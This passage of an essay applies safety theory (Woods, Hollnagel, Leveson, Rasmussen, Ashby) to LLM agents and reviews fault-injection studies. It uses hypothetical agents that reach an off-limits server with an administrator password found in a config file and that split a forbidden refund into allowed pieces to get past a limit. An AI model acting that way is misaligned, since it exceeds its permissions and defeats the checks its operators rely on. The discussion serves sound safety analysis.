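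The same researchers also measure graceful extensibility, but they define it more narrowly than Woods does. They increase the stress step by step and find the highest level at which a system stays within thresholds for progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety. In a single run, any breach counts as a failure. For a family of tasks, however, they average several of the lowest scores, so a system can break the safety threshold and still count as within its capacity. A system does well on this measure if its performance declines gradually and predictably.

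A streaming service that loses its record of where a viewer stopped can play the film from the beginning, because its engineers planned for that failure. Hochstein would call this graceful degradation. Extensibility means doing something nobody planned. In the Oddly Influenced interview, he recalls that corrupted data once forced Netflix to redeploy a very large number of services when its tools could redeploy only one. The engineers met in a room, listed the services in a shared spreadsheet and divided up the job of contacting each owner.

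### Cross-purposes and outdated behavior

Units work at cross-purposes when each adapts sensibly to its own situation but the combined result is bad for the whole system. In a burning building, crews who spray from opposite sides can drive the fire toward each other, and one crew can cut off another's escape route. Woods thinks units can offset this risk by synchronizing well across roles and levels.

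Companies may well create the same conditions with agents. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), business units naturally automate their work independently, yet the onboarding agent has to coordinate with the agent that grants access to computer systems. Suppose the access agent runs short of software licenses and takes some back from accounts that nobody has logged in to, including those of several people who start work on Monday. The onboarding agent then requests new licenses for them, which leaves the access agent short again. Each agent keeps correcting a problem that the other keeps causing, and both can record a long series of successes. A larger step budget would help an agent that was close to decompensation, but it would only let these two continue for longer.

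The remaining pattern is getting stuck in outdated behavior, where a system relies too much on what worked before. Woods's example is the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Insulating foam had struck earlier shuttles during launch without causing a disaster. When it struck Columbia's wing, managers discounted the signs of danger, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Woods attributes the managers' response to production pressure, although the indicators showed that the system was operating well outside its boundaries. He recommends proactive learning, which means revising one's model as evidence builds up, before anything collapses.

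Hochstein gives the Oddly Influenced host a less deadly example. During an incident at Netflix, computers began resending an unusual amount of network data, and some engineers were convinced that the network was at fault. The cause was a bug that made the company trace nearly every request in detail instead of one in a thousand, which overloaded the processors and disrupted network traffic. Hochstein adds that monitoring dashboards can encourage such mistakes, because teams tend to design them around the last incident.

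An agent could go wrong in the same way if its harness supplies notes from earlier tasks. Suppose it reads in a note that resent data means network trouble. The agent restarts a router, then changes a setting, then switches to another connection. It looks adaptive because it tries something new after each failure, but it never questions the diagnosis.

### The literal-minded machine

In *Risks Out-of-Control*, the slides for a talk, Woods (2025) addressed AI agents directly and returned to a warning about literal-minded machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1950. Such a machine can't detect whether its model matches the world it is in, so actions that are right according to the model may do harm in the real world.

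The online shop's agent was literal-minded in this sense on the morning when its logs were an hour old. It raised the connection limit on all five servers, which would have been reasonable if every region had the same problem, but only Frankfurt had it.

Better models may not solve this, because Woods expects people to delegate more authority to more capable machines, so that the machines' mistakes have larger consequences. He and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker call this danger "strong and wrong". Still, a language-model agent is less literal-minded than the machines Wiener knew. It can check the date on a log file or ask whether the problem is regional, if it considers the possibility. The results of *When Tools Fail* suggest that agents often don't consider it when faults are deceptive. Old logs look just like new ones, so they don't alert an agent to a problem the way an error message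 does.

Woods would not leave it to the agent to notice. He wants engineers to design for joint activity, meaning work in which people and machines depend on one another, and Woods offers five proposals:

- Study how automation helped or hindered people in past incidents, as Rayo and colleagues did for eighteen aviation cases.
- Help people manage which software agents are active, and what each is doing, as the situation changes.
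- Draw "What's Next" diagrams that show what each software agent will do next, given everything else that is going on.
- Keep track of capacity for maneuver, and adapt before saturation.
- Test how well people and agents coordinate when something disrupts their work, and how well they resume it afterwards.

Some of these are much more developed than others. Woods acknowledges that What's Next diagrams exist only as custom examples, without scalable tools. They may also suit an autopilot better than a language model, because an autopilot's next mode follows from rules that engineers can look up. A language-model agent could list its next five steps but might drop four of them after reading the result of the first. Woods cites demonstrations of capacity for maneuver with flight-deck automation and with networks of digital services, but none with language-model agents.

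The case for joint testing is stronger. Woods reports findings that AI assistance sometimes helped and sometimes harmed people's performance as problem difficulty varied, and that the AI's explanations did not improve joint performance. A company that plans to have a person supervise its agent should therefore test the two together, and shouldn't assume that the agent's explanation of a bad workaround will help the person catch it.

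Woods also accuses the industry of racing toward "safety and systems engineering malpractice". His main example of a modern breakdown is the Amazon Web Services outage of October 20, 2025, when a failure in one place cut off critical services for many organizations with no obvious connection to it. The outage is good evidence that modern infrastructure is highly interdependent, but much weaker evidence about AI agents. Most of Woods's evidence about machines doing the wrong thing comes from aircraft.

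### Which parts researchers can test

Few people would deny that resources are finite, that change continues, that surprises will keep coming or that every viewpoint is partial, and experiments are unlikely to refute these claims. They are useful as heuristics. A developer who takes them seriously will ask what the agent should do after every listed fallback has failed. Woods also uses the word "heuristic" for his "Messy 9", a list of recurring troubles that includes congestion, cascades and lag.

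Experiments could show that other parts of the theory are false. To test the claim that units need their neighbors, researchers could give each of several groups of agents the same total number of steps, and let the agents in half of the groups pass unused steps to one another. If both halves collapsed at the same level of stress, that would count against Woods, at least for steps. To test whether base and extended capacity compete, researchers could cut an agent's step limit to suit ordinary tasks and see whether it does worse mainly on unusual ones. They could also ask an agent how many more failures it can absorb, cause that many, and compare its answer with what happens. Woods would predict that the agent's answers are usually wrong.

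The theory's weakest point is capacity for maneuver, because there is no standard way to measure it. Without a measurement from before the event, an analyst can attribute any collapse to too little capacity and any recovery to enough of it, so no outcome can count against the theory. Agents offer a better chance of fixing this than hospitals do, because a harness can count the remaining steps and minutes exactly, as well as how much text the model still has room for. The remaining routes are harder to count, since they depend on what the agent thinks of trying. Before counting them for the reporting agent, a researcher would also have to decide whether the password in the configuration file is part of its capacity.

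## Theory: Leveson's objection and the problem of setting bounds

Leveson would ask, without needing to decide whether the password was part of the agent's capacity, whether using it put the company's systems into a state that could lead to a serious loss. Her alternative to Safety-II, which she calls Safety-III, starts from that question. She set it out in 2020 and revised it for health care in 2026.

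### Safety as the control of hazards

Leveson defines safety as freedom from losses that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. The stakeholders first name those losses, such as deaths or polluted land. Engineers then identify the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses, and write safety constraints to keep the system out of those states. For example, a chemical plant's goal may be to produce a certain weight of ethylene a day, and one of its safety constraints is that it must do so without an explosion.

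Engineers of this school prefer remedies that eliminate a hazard. In a hospital, for example, someone may connect a feeding tube to a line meant for medication. The best remedy is to make connectors that don't fit each other. Policies and training come second because they only make the mistake rarer. Staff also need a way to notice and reverse the mistake before it harms the patient. For the reporting agent, deleting the administrator's password from the configuration file is like changing the connectors, and an instruction to use only the read-only copy is like a hospital policy.

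Safety-III differs from older safety engineering mainly in how it explains accidents. Engineers used to look for a chain of failures with a root cause at the start. Leveson asks why the system's controls did not prevent the loss. In one case, a nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, but this operation was new to the hospital and required it. Nobody had told the nurse, the doctor's handoff did not cover it, and the electronic record did not specify who was responsible. Investigators applied Leveson's methods only after the third such case. Hollnagel could describe the nurse's case in much the same way, as ordinary work that no longer suited its conditions.

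### The dispute, point by point

Leveson calls Safety-I a straw man. She has never met an engineer who believed that designers could foresee everything, and engineers commonly call what they miss "unknown unknowns". She suspects that Hollnagel based his description on workplace safety, where some managers do expect workers to follow procedures exactly.

If so, he has a good reply, because workplace safety is a large field. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020) describe safety departments that decide centrally what is safe and then look for deviations. They cite a survey of 5,495 people in 12 countries, in which most respondents checked compliance with procedures and investigated accidents. Most also assessed risks in advance, so even this group was not purely reactive. Hollnagel seems to have described a real way of working, but not the one aircraft designers use.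 Agent developers are closer to aircraft designers, since they can build limits into the product.

Leveson also finds "things that go right" too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota more often while releasing more toxic waste, so successes and failures can increase together. Hollnagel's fuller definition, quoted by the safety consultant Cooper (2020) in *The Emperor has no clothes*, partly addresses this by referring to "intended and acceptable outcomes", which would exclude a day's production that poisons a river. But somebody still has to decide which outcomes are unacceptable, and Leveson's definition starts from that decision. Her definition depends on judgment too, and she grants that science cannot settle how safe is safe enough, because the answer depends on people's values.

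More successes therefore need not mean fewer losses. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a month and does harm in 10 of them. The company then gives it 10,000 tasks a month, and it does harm in 60. Successes have risen from 990 to 9,940 and the rate of harm has fallen from 1% to 0.6%, but harm occurs in six times as many tasks. Hollnagel can answer that, for a fixed amount of work, every additional acceptable outcome means one fewer unacceptable one. That is true, but a company that finds an agent cheap and useful will probably give it more work.

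Leveson's most serious objection is that success leads to overconfidence. When nothing bad happens, people conclude that the risk has fallen, although only their perception of it has changed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had been used hundreds of times before a design flaw and a change in its operators' habits led to a massive overdose. Arithmetic supports her, since an agent with a 1% chance of doing harm each night has a 37% chance of getting through 100 nights without doing any.

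Hollnagel's best reply is that he studies successes to learn how work gets done, not to count them as proof of safety. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital secretary who kept a personal checklist for patients taking blood thinners before surgery. This was not formally the secretary's job, but when a treatment plan departed from standard practice, the secretary could phone the doctors and ask whether they meant it. An accident investigator might never hear of the checklist, because it helps to prevent the accidents that would bring an investigator in. A manager who didn't know about it could remove a safeguard by reorganizing the office.

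### Flexible operators, under conditions

Leveson still wants people in complex systems because designers cannot specify the safe action for every situation, and she does not want operators to follow rules blindly. Variability concerns her only when it takes the system outside safe boundaries, and she wants designs that stay safe even then.

Hollnagel and Leveson disagree mainly about constraints, which Hollnagel distrusts because they also prevent successes. Leveson's counterexample is the locked cockpit door, which keeps attackers away from the pilots. In 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain. Hollnagel could fairly cite this case, because the lock prevented a rescue. Leveson accepts that risk because she thinks attackers are a much more likely threat than a suicidal pilot. Her approach is more useful here, since knowing that every constraint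 has drawbacks does not tell a designer which ones to impose.

She also doubts that people can be flexible unless the design helps them. They need to know that something has gone wrong, get accurate information in time to use it, and have some means of acting. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, trained operators tried to respond to the tsunami, but it had flooded the electrical equipment they needed. In some aircraft incidents, the autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could, and Leveson reports that the pilots then had too little time to diagnose the problem. She warns that designers are sometimes so sure their systems can correct themselves that they leave people no proper way to intervene.

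These conditions also apply to software controllers. The reporting agent had many ways to act but no way to detect that the accounting server was off limits. Leveson would therefore blame the design as much as the agent.

Leveson also defines resilience differently from Hollnagel. For her, a resilient system maintains its safety constraints when something unplanned happens. An agent that stops at the first timeout without writing its report can easily meet that standard, but it does badly by Hollnagel's, which requires the system to sustain its operations. Many arguments about whether self-correction makes agents "more resilient" are probably about whether people want agents to maintain safety constraints or to keep operating.

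### Thin evidence on both sides

Neither theory has much experimental support. Verhagen and colleagues found few studies that had developed, tested and evaluated a Safety-II intervention in health care. Researchers have used FRAM in many settings but often struggle to show that the process they studied improved afterwards. Hollnagel recommends dampening variability that is getting out of control, but he gives little guidance on how to do this except by returning to the constraints that Safety-II criticizes.

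It also seems odd to judge Safety-II by counting adverse events, since its supporters say that such counts miss the point. Verhagen and colleagues suggest assessing abilities such as learning and responding, perhaps with portfolios like those used in professional education. A hospital could then show that its staff had become better at responding, but it would still have to show that patients benefited.

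Cooper is much harsher. He argues that Safety-II and related movements consist of untested propositions, and that no peer-reviewed study shows whether they improve safety. Regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand had adopted such ideas anyway. But this lack of evidence doesn't show that the ideas cause harm, and conventional practice has a similar gap. Provan and colleagues, who favor Safety-II, note that no compelling empirical evidence shows that safety professionals improve their organizations' safety outcomes.

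Leveson points to commercial aviation, which has used system safety engineering to reduce its accident rate to a very low level. This is a better record than Safety-II has, but aircraft, training and regulation all changed over the same decades, so the record doesn't show how much her methods contributed. Her evidence from health care is preliminary, and much of what she cites is theses and workshop presentations.

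Some successes fit both theories. In the Michigan Keystone project, hospitals used a checklist and a cart stocked with the right supplies to greatly reduce bloodstream infections from catheters. This seems to support the use of constraints, but Verhagen and colleagues point out that teams also had to redesign their daily routines and adapt the checklist to their own wards. The project can't show whether the constraints or the adaptation mattered more, but it suggests that a constraint may need some local adaptation to work at all.

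### Drift toward the boundary

The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen influenced both sides. Hollnagel once worked with him, and Leveson took her conditions for flexible operators from his work. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured an organization's way of working as a point that moves within a space with three boundaries. The organization goes broke if the point crosses the first, and its staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, beyond which accidents become likely.

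Managers press for efficiency, which moves the point away from bankruptcy. Workers look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push it toward the third boundary. People also keep trying small changes, and Rasmussen compares the result to Brownian motion, the random motion of particles in a liquid. This motion has no direction of its own, but it drifts under steady pressure. Safety campaigns push the other way. An organization may also try to keep a margin for error, but it can measure that margin only from where it believes the boundary is.

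Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the business had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Each was trying to save time or money in one area, and none could see how the decisions combined. Once these decisions had been made, one person's act was enough to set off the disaster.

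An agent that starts every night from the same instructions does not drift from month to month, but the people around it can. Suppose an engineer spends ten minutes approving each change the agent proposes, and the last 200 changes were all fine. Dropping the approval would save money and reduce the engineer's workload, and there is no visible reason to keep it. Andrew Hatch, an engineering manager at Cisco ThousandEyes, applied Rasmussen's model to AI in a November 2026 talk at the software conference QCon SF. He sees pressure to make agents cheaper while giving them more to do, and warns that a system can drift while it still appears to operate normally.

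Adding a safeguard may not stop the drift. Rasmussen often found that people adapted to local safety improvements in unpredicted ways that offset them. For example, a company that installs a spending limit might feel safe enough to stop reading its agent's logs. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen wanted visible indicators of where safe conditions end, because competition constantly pushes people to adapt. For an agent, an error message reading "access denied: finance staff only" would be such an indicator.

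### Why a varied world calls for a varied controller

If variation is dangerous, a company might give its agent only two or three permitted responses. The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby showed what this costs. A controller that reacts in the same way to two different disturbances will generally get two different results. To hold the result steady, it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to counter. This is the law of requisite variety, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as an inequality:

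V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, here the logarithm of the number of distinct possibilities. D is the disturbances, R the controller's responses and E the outcomes that matter. K is buffering, the variety that something passive absorbs before the controller has to act. If an agent has two responses to eight equally troublesome faults and no buffering, then in base-2 logarithms V(E) is at least 3 − 1 = 2, so at least four different outcomes remain however well the agent chooses. With eight responses, it could reduce the outcomes to one. If a spare database reduced the eight cases to four, K would be 1, and the two-response agent could reduce the outcomes to two.

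This supports Hollnagel, because an agent that can only retry will not cope with a renamed column or an expired login. It also explains why a capable agent is harder to predict, as an observer has more possible actions to consider. But variety does not always make a system unpredictable. A harness with a fixed rule for each of 500 error codes is predictable, unlike an agent that composes its own responses.

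The law also has limits. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. The variety a controller needs also depends on which outcomes matter. The agent needs many responses if the company wants a finished report every night, but if the company only wants the accounting server left alone, the agent can respond to all eight faults by stopping. Where stopping is safe, as it is for most office work, an agent therefore needs much less freedom to be safe than to be useful. An aircraft in flight has no equally safe way to stop.

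### Three things to bound

People who say that an agent's behavior is "hard to bound" may be referring to the path the agent takes, the states it can reach or the losses it can cause.

| What the company bounds | For the reporting agent | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Path | It queries the database, then the copy, then stops | Nothing, so it can't find a route nobody planned |
| States | Its account can read sales data but cannot change anything or reach the accounting server | Which queries it makes, and in what order |
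| Losses | Hourly backups limit the damage to one hour's entries | The agent may still damage the database |

We can bound a system's losses without predicting the sequence of actions it will take. Suppose the system starts in a safe state and the harness permits an action only if it leads from one safe state to another. Then, by induction, every sequence of permitted actions ends in a safe state, however long or strange it is. This is why Leveson can want both flexible operators and strict constraints.

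The proof fails if its assumptions are false. For example, the limits may apply to single actions when the harm adds up over many, as with the agent that splits a forbidden $5,000 refund into five allowed ones. A limit on the daily total would stop it, because the harness would then treat the money already refunded as part of the current state. Earlier actions can also make a harmless action harmful. Reading customers' addresses may be fine, and so may sending an email, but an email sent after reading the addresses can leak them. The harness therefore has to record what the agent has read and include that history in the state.

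The safeguard may also be wrong about the system's state. Leveson describes an Airbus A320 landing in Warsaw, where software kept the pilots from using reverse thrust to slow the aircraft because it treated their action as a mistake. The agent may also be able to change its own limits, which would make them only advisory. Finally, someone has to foresee the hazard before they can set a limit to prevent it. The online shop's engineers would cap total database connections only if they realized that the database could be overloaded.

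Bounds on losses are weakest where nobody can undo the damage. For example, backups can restore a customer list that an agent deletes, but they can't reverse the harm if the agent publishes it.

### What persistence costs

Some jobs cannot be done under a rule that excludes all harm. An agent that repairs live servers needs permission to change them, and any change may go wrong. The company then has to think about probabilities. But Aven (2022) found in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* that the literature on Safety-I, Safety-II and Safety-III addresses risk only to a limited degree.

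Suppose each attempt at a repair succeeds with probability *s* and causes harm with probability *h*. Either outcome ends the task, and otherwise the agent tries again. After at most *n* attempts, the probability of harm is

*h* / (*s* + *h*) × [1 − (1 − *s* − *h*)ⁿ]

and the probability of success is the same expression with *s* in place of the first *h*. The table uses invented numbers, with *h* = 0.01 throughout. The repair is possible in the middle two columns, where *s* = 0.3. In the last column it is blocked, so *s* = 0.

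| Attempts allowed | Possible task: completed | Possible task: harm | Blocked task: harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 2.7% | 5% |
| 10 | 94% | 3% | 10% |
| 20 | 97% | 3% | 18% |
| 80 | 97% | 3% | 55% |

On a possible task, persistence adds little risk because the agent usually succeeds soon and stops. Even with unlimited attempts, the risk of harm cannot exceed *h*/(*s* + *h*), or about 3.2%. On a blocked task, the agent keeps trying until it causes harm or reaches the limit on attempts. Raising that limit from 10 to 80 adds about 2 percentage points to the completion rate on possible tasks and 46 points to the risk of harm on blocked ones.

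The agent does not know which kind of task it has, but each failure makes it more likely that the task is blocked. Suppose 5% of tasks are blocked. After ten failures without harm, the chance that this one is blocked is about 66%, and after 18 failures the next attempt is more likely to do harm than to succeed. If harm is ten times as bad as success is good, the agent should stop after 11 failures. A limit of around ten attempts would therefore be sensible here, and a company could calculate a limit for its own agent if it had estimates of the three probabilities. However, *h* may be too small to measure in testing and still matter over thousands of tasks.

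The model assumes that every attempt is equally risky. Repeating a read-only query may carry almost no risk, so eighty attempts waste little but time. But if an agent invents a new approach after each failure, its attempts may become riskier. It will probably try the ordinary routes first, and as these run out it may turn to stranger ones, such as using an old password. If so, *h* rises as *s* falls, and the danger is greater than the table shows. A bound on reachable states can remove the worst of those late attempts, while a limit on attempts only makes them less likely. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents persist in this way.

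### Guided adaptability and bounded autonomy

Several researchers have tried to combine control with adaptation. Provan and colleagues call their version guided adaptability. They keep central planning and hazard analysis but replace "plan and conform" with "plan and revise". The organization tries to anticipate trouble, keeps resources in reserve, shares information between departments and learns from everyday work. Safety professionals spend time with front-line staff and decide which of the staff's adaptations to support and which to discourage. They also defend decisions to sacrifice production for safety, and might celebrate a contract the company lost because its bid included the cost of working safely.

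A company could do much of this with an agent. Somebody might read its tool calls each week, turn a good workaround into an approved route, and block a bad one by deleting a password. But Provan and colleagues wrote that only people can adapt to a complex and changing world, and their method assumes that adaptations spread slowly enough for a professional to notice them. An agent can invent and use a workaround within seconds, so weekly review helps only with workarounds whose effects the company can reverse.

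Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, place more of the control before the action. They write about AI, mainly in robots, that helps to run critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies. They argue for bounded autonomy, in which the degree of human control depends on the task:

- The system acts alone, within preset safety limits, when people would be too slow, as in balancing a power grid within milliseconds.
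- A person supervises and can take over during steady work such as predictive maintenance.
- A person must approve each action when a mistake could do great harm, as in restoring service after a failure.
- People set the goals and limits themselves in a crisis, when the choices are political or ethical as well as technical.

Sharma and Pursiainen note that European law is already moving in this direction. The EU's AI Act calls for high-risk systems to have, where relevant, built-in constraints that they cannot override. An international standards document also discusses surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that contain no AI. Both would count as safety constraints in Leveson's sense.

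Their argument is conceptual, and they do not test the scheme. They expect AI to do badly in crises because it learns from past data, but they admit that stress and information overload worsen people's judgment too. The scheme depends on somebody noticing when a change in the situation calls for a different level of control. If that is left to the agent, it has to recognize when something is surprising, and its ability to do so is in doubt. The harness can apply a simpler test and require approval whenever the agent tries to use a source or permission that is not on its list. The reporting agent would then have needed approval before opening the accounting server. Nobody was awake to give it, so the report would have been late, and the company would have to accept that possibility in advance.

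## Experiments: noticing and recovering from faults

A harness can require approval before an agent uses an unlisted source, but that rule won't catch a wrong number from a listed one. In an unattended system, often only the agent can notice such an error. Researchers have tested whether agents do notice by deliberately breaking their tools. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that this is done because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for.

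Suppose an agent tries to renew a customer's software subscription for $1,200 and the payment service doesn't reply. To recover, the agent has to notice that the missing reply is a problem and then replan, perhaps by looking up the payment instead of sending it again. If the customer has paid twice, somebody has to restore the account by refunding one payment. The agent also has to finish the job by renewing the subscription and reporting accurately what happened. An agent may be good at one of these steps and bad at another, and a benchmark that records only completed tasks can't show which.

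### A short history of self-correction

Reflexion and Self-Refine, both from 2023, shaped later work. In Reflexion, an agent writes down a lesson after a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. In Self-Refine, a model criticizes its own draft, revises it and repeats the process. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) points out that both methods assume the model has already detected a problem.

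*FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) cites two 2024 studies in which models often failed to correct themselves without outside feedback. This is not very surprising, since a model that checks its own answer has only the knowledge that produced the mistake. An agent with tools is better off because it gets new information when a program crashes or a database rejects a query. Developers also began to train models on tool use, and sometimes on tool failures. Kraishan reports that one such training method, PALADIN, raised agents' recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%.

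It is less clear that asking an agent to reflect adds much. *ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) compared Reflexion with ReAct, a simpler and now standard pattern in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 injected faults and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52. This result gives no sign that reflection helps, but it doesn't show that reflection is harmful either, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

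Agarwal and Jain, who work for the vendor Failproof AI, ran a more careful test on a GPT-5.6 model doing command-line tasks. In one typical failure, the agent built a working server, confirmed that it responded, and then stopped, but the server shut down when the agent's session ended. They wrote rules for such failures. If the agent tried to stop in this situation, the harness sent it an instruction to relaunch the server so that it would keep running after the session ended, and then to test it with a separate command. The rules covered 14 tasks, and the agent attempted each one twice under five conditions.

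| What the harness added | Successful attempts out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 |
| Targeted rules | 17 |
| Generic review text at the same moments | 10 |
| An instruction to verify the result | 11 |
| A request to reconsider the solution | 12 |

With only 14 tasks, the advantage of the targeted rules over generic text remains uncertain (*p* = 0.061). But the general requests made almost no difference, even though they interrupted the agent as often as the rules did. The rules also came from failures that Agarwal and Jain had already studied, so they give an agent a response to known trouble. By Woods's definition, they are one more mechanism, and a real surprise could fall outside it.

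### Replanning in 2025

In *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025), agents often failed to find another solution even when told to look for one. The researchers gave models 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 functions for answering them. Every question had at least two solutions that used different functions. When an agent tried its first solution, the researchers disabled the function and returned an error message with an instruction to try another.

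Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4% of the questions correctly without the fault and 41.1% with it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 38.4%. Across the five main models, the relative drop in accuracy ranged from 36.5% to 44.9%. Larger models gave more correct answers overall, but the fault still lowered their accuracy.

More than half of the failures occurred because the agent's searches never returned the right function. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 only three functions to choose from, the fault reduced its accuracy only slightly. This suggests agents had more trouble finding a substitute in a large library than recognizing that they needed one.

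### Loud and quiet failures

Kraishan's study, published in October 2026, separates noticing from the later steps. It used 24 tasks from a public benchmark, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. Six models did the tasks with working tools and with each of four faults:

- In a timeout, the tool returns a timeout error.
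- When a tool is missing, the harness reports it as unavailable.
- In schema drift, the tool rejects a request as if somebody had renamed one of its parameters.
- In silent corruption, the call succeeds but the agent gets a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20 to 60 percent off or a list with one item missing.

Each fault occurred once per run. Kraishan analyzed 1,694 of the 1,920 trials, excluding those in which a planned fault did not occur. A language model read what the agent wrote after the relevant tool call and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge was not told which trials contained faults. It agreed with a human in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both coded. An agent that noticed a fault but wrote nothing about it counted as not noticing.

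| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| A correct result | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A timeout | 91.6% |
| A missing-tool error | 91.2% |
| A renamed-parameter error | 91.2% |

Agents noticed the three explicit errors almost equally often, 91.3% of the time overall, even though the errors call for different responses. Each came with an error message, which an agent can read without knowing anything about the task. To catch a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else it knows, for example that a car's fuel level can't exceed its tank's capacity.

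False alarms also matter. If 5% of the results an agent receives are silently wrong, then at Kraishan's rates the agent would treat about 28% of all results as problems, and only about one in ten of those would be wrong. A person who had to look into every such report would probably soon stop reading them.

Other tests have found the same gap. In *AgentCheck* (2026), agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 runs out of 10 when a tool failed to execute, depending on the fault, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the tool returned bad data. Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 variants, which are all older than the current frontier models, so current agents may well notice more faults. But *When Tools Fail* tested several newer models, and wrong values still harmed their performance far more than errors did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked, 49% after a temporary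 error and 6% after a temporary wrong value.

Warning models about possible failures can help. *When Tools Fail* tested a prompt that did this. With the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 28% of the tasks with a temporary wrong value, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 7% to 43%. Kraishan added a line telling Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning, to check whether each result was what it expected. The share of wrong values it noticed went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The two studies used different prompts, tasks and models, so it is hard to say why only one of the prompts worked. Even with the successful prompt, agents completed far fewer tasks than they did with working tools.

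### Acting without noticing

Three of Kraishan's models were reasoning variants, which work through a problem at greater length before they act. They noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was an estimated 2.4 points lower, a difference well within what chance could produce.

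The pattern was clearest for Qwen3. One of the other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Three pairs of models are too few to establish what reasoning models do in general, but enough to show that a change of plan is poor evidence that an agent has understood what went wrong. The agent may be trying something new for another reason while still relying on a false number it read two steps earlier.

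Noticing a fault doesn't guarantee recovery either. Agents that noticed the fault recovered in 55.6% of trials, and those that missed it in 55.7%. These totals are misleading because wrong values were the easiest faults to miss and also among the easier ones to recover from. When Kraishan compared trials with the same fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, but this advantage became too small to distinguish from chance once the comparison also accounted for which model was running.

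The definition of recovery explains part of this. Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if it left the simulated environment in the same state as one of its own fault-free runs. An agent that only reads a wrong value may change nothing in the environment and so count as recovered. For example, if the nightly reporting agent reads a false sales total, it gives the managers a false report but leaves every database correct.

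After a fault, agents sometimes called the same tool repeatedly. Depending on the fault, 12.5% to 22.2% of Kraishan's trials included at least three consecutive calls to one tool. Fewer than 2% of trials included three identical calls in a row, so the agents almost always changed the request between calls. A harness that stops only identical retries would therefore miss nearly all of this repetition.

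### Do different paths reach the same place?

GitHub Next argued that an agent's path may vary with its surroundings and still lead to the same goal. Kraishan's fault-free runs test this claim under easy conditions, since nothing in the surroundings changed. Two such runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The rate was 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning and 41.7% for three of the other models.

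This counts against the claim, though not decisively. Every recorded part of the final state had to match, so two different but equally good outcomes could count as a disagreement. Almost a quarter of the fault-free runs also ended because they reached the limit of 15 tool calls, and runs cut off partway may end in different states.

Agarwal and Jain's results avoid the first problem, because an automatic test judged whether each solution worked. They ran each of three GPT-5.6 models twice on 87 tasks without their rules. Depending on the model, 16 to 19 tasks succeeded in one run and failed in the other. So for about a fifth of tasks, the outcome also varied between runs, even with the same model and instructions.

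This also changes how researchers should judge the damage from a fault. Agents in Kraishan's study ended in the expected state in 59.6% of trials after a timeout, 59.2% after a parameter change and 60.4% after a wrong value. Without the 63.3% figure for comparison, a reader might blame each of these faults for failures in about two in five trials. Only a missing tool clearly made things worse, lowering the rate to 39.9%.

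### Charging the customer once

Restoring the right state is harder when the agent doesn't know the current state. If the $1,200 request never reached the payment service, the agent should send it again. But if the service charged the customer and only its reply was lost, resending the request will charge the customer twice, which is called a duplicate side effect. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases, so it can't tell which happened by reasoning further about the message.

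One remedy is idempotency, which means doing something several times has the same effect as doing it once. The agent attaches a unique key to the payment request, such as "renewal 99, November", and the service stores the key with the charge. If another request arrives with the same key, the service doesn't charge the customer again.

Another remedy is to refund the extra charge. This only partly reverses the mistake, because the customer may have been overdrawn for three days. The agent also has to know that there were two charges, since refunding a single charge would give the subscription away.

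*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents recover from faults by running each task once normally and once with a fault. Two small Llama models completed 83.54% of tasks without a fault. When the confirmation of a completed action was lost, they recovered in only 46.72% of the cases they had completed without the fault. With a simple retry rule, 53.33% of runs produced a duplicate effect.

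Newer models did no better. Under the simple retry rule, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21% of such cases and the Llama models in 43%. These figures partly reflect the retry rule rather than the models' judgment, because the harness automatically resent failed calls up to three times.

The timing of the fault made a large difference. Sah and colleagues compared recovery rates for two recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on four tasks in which an interruption could leave a change half finished.

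| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the state, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

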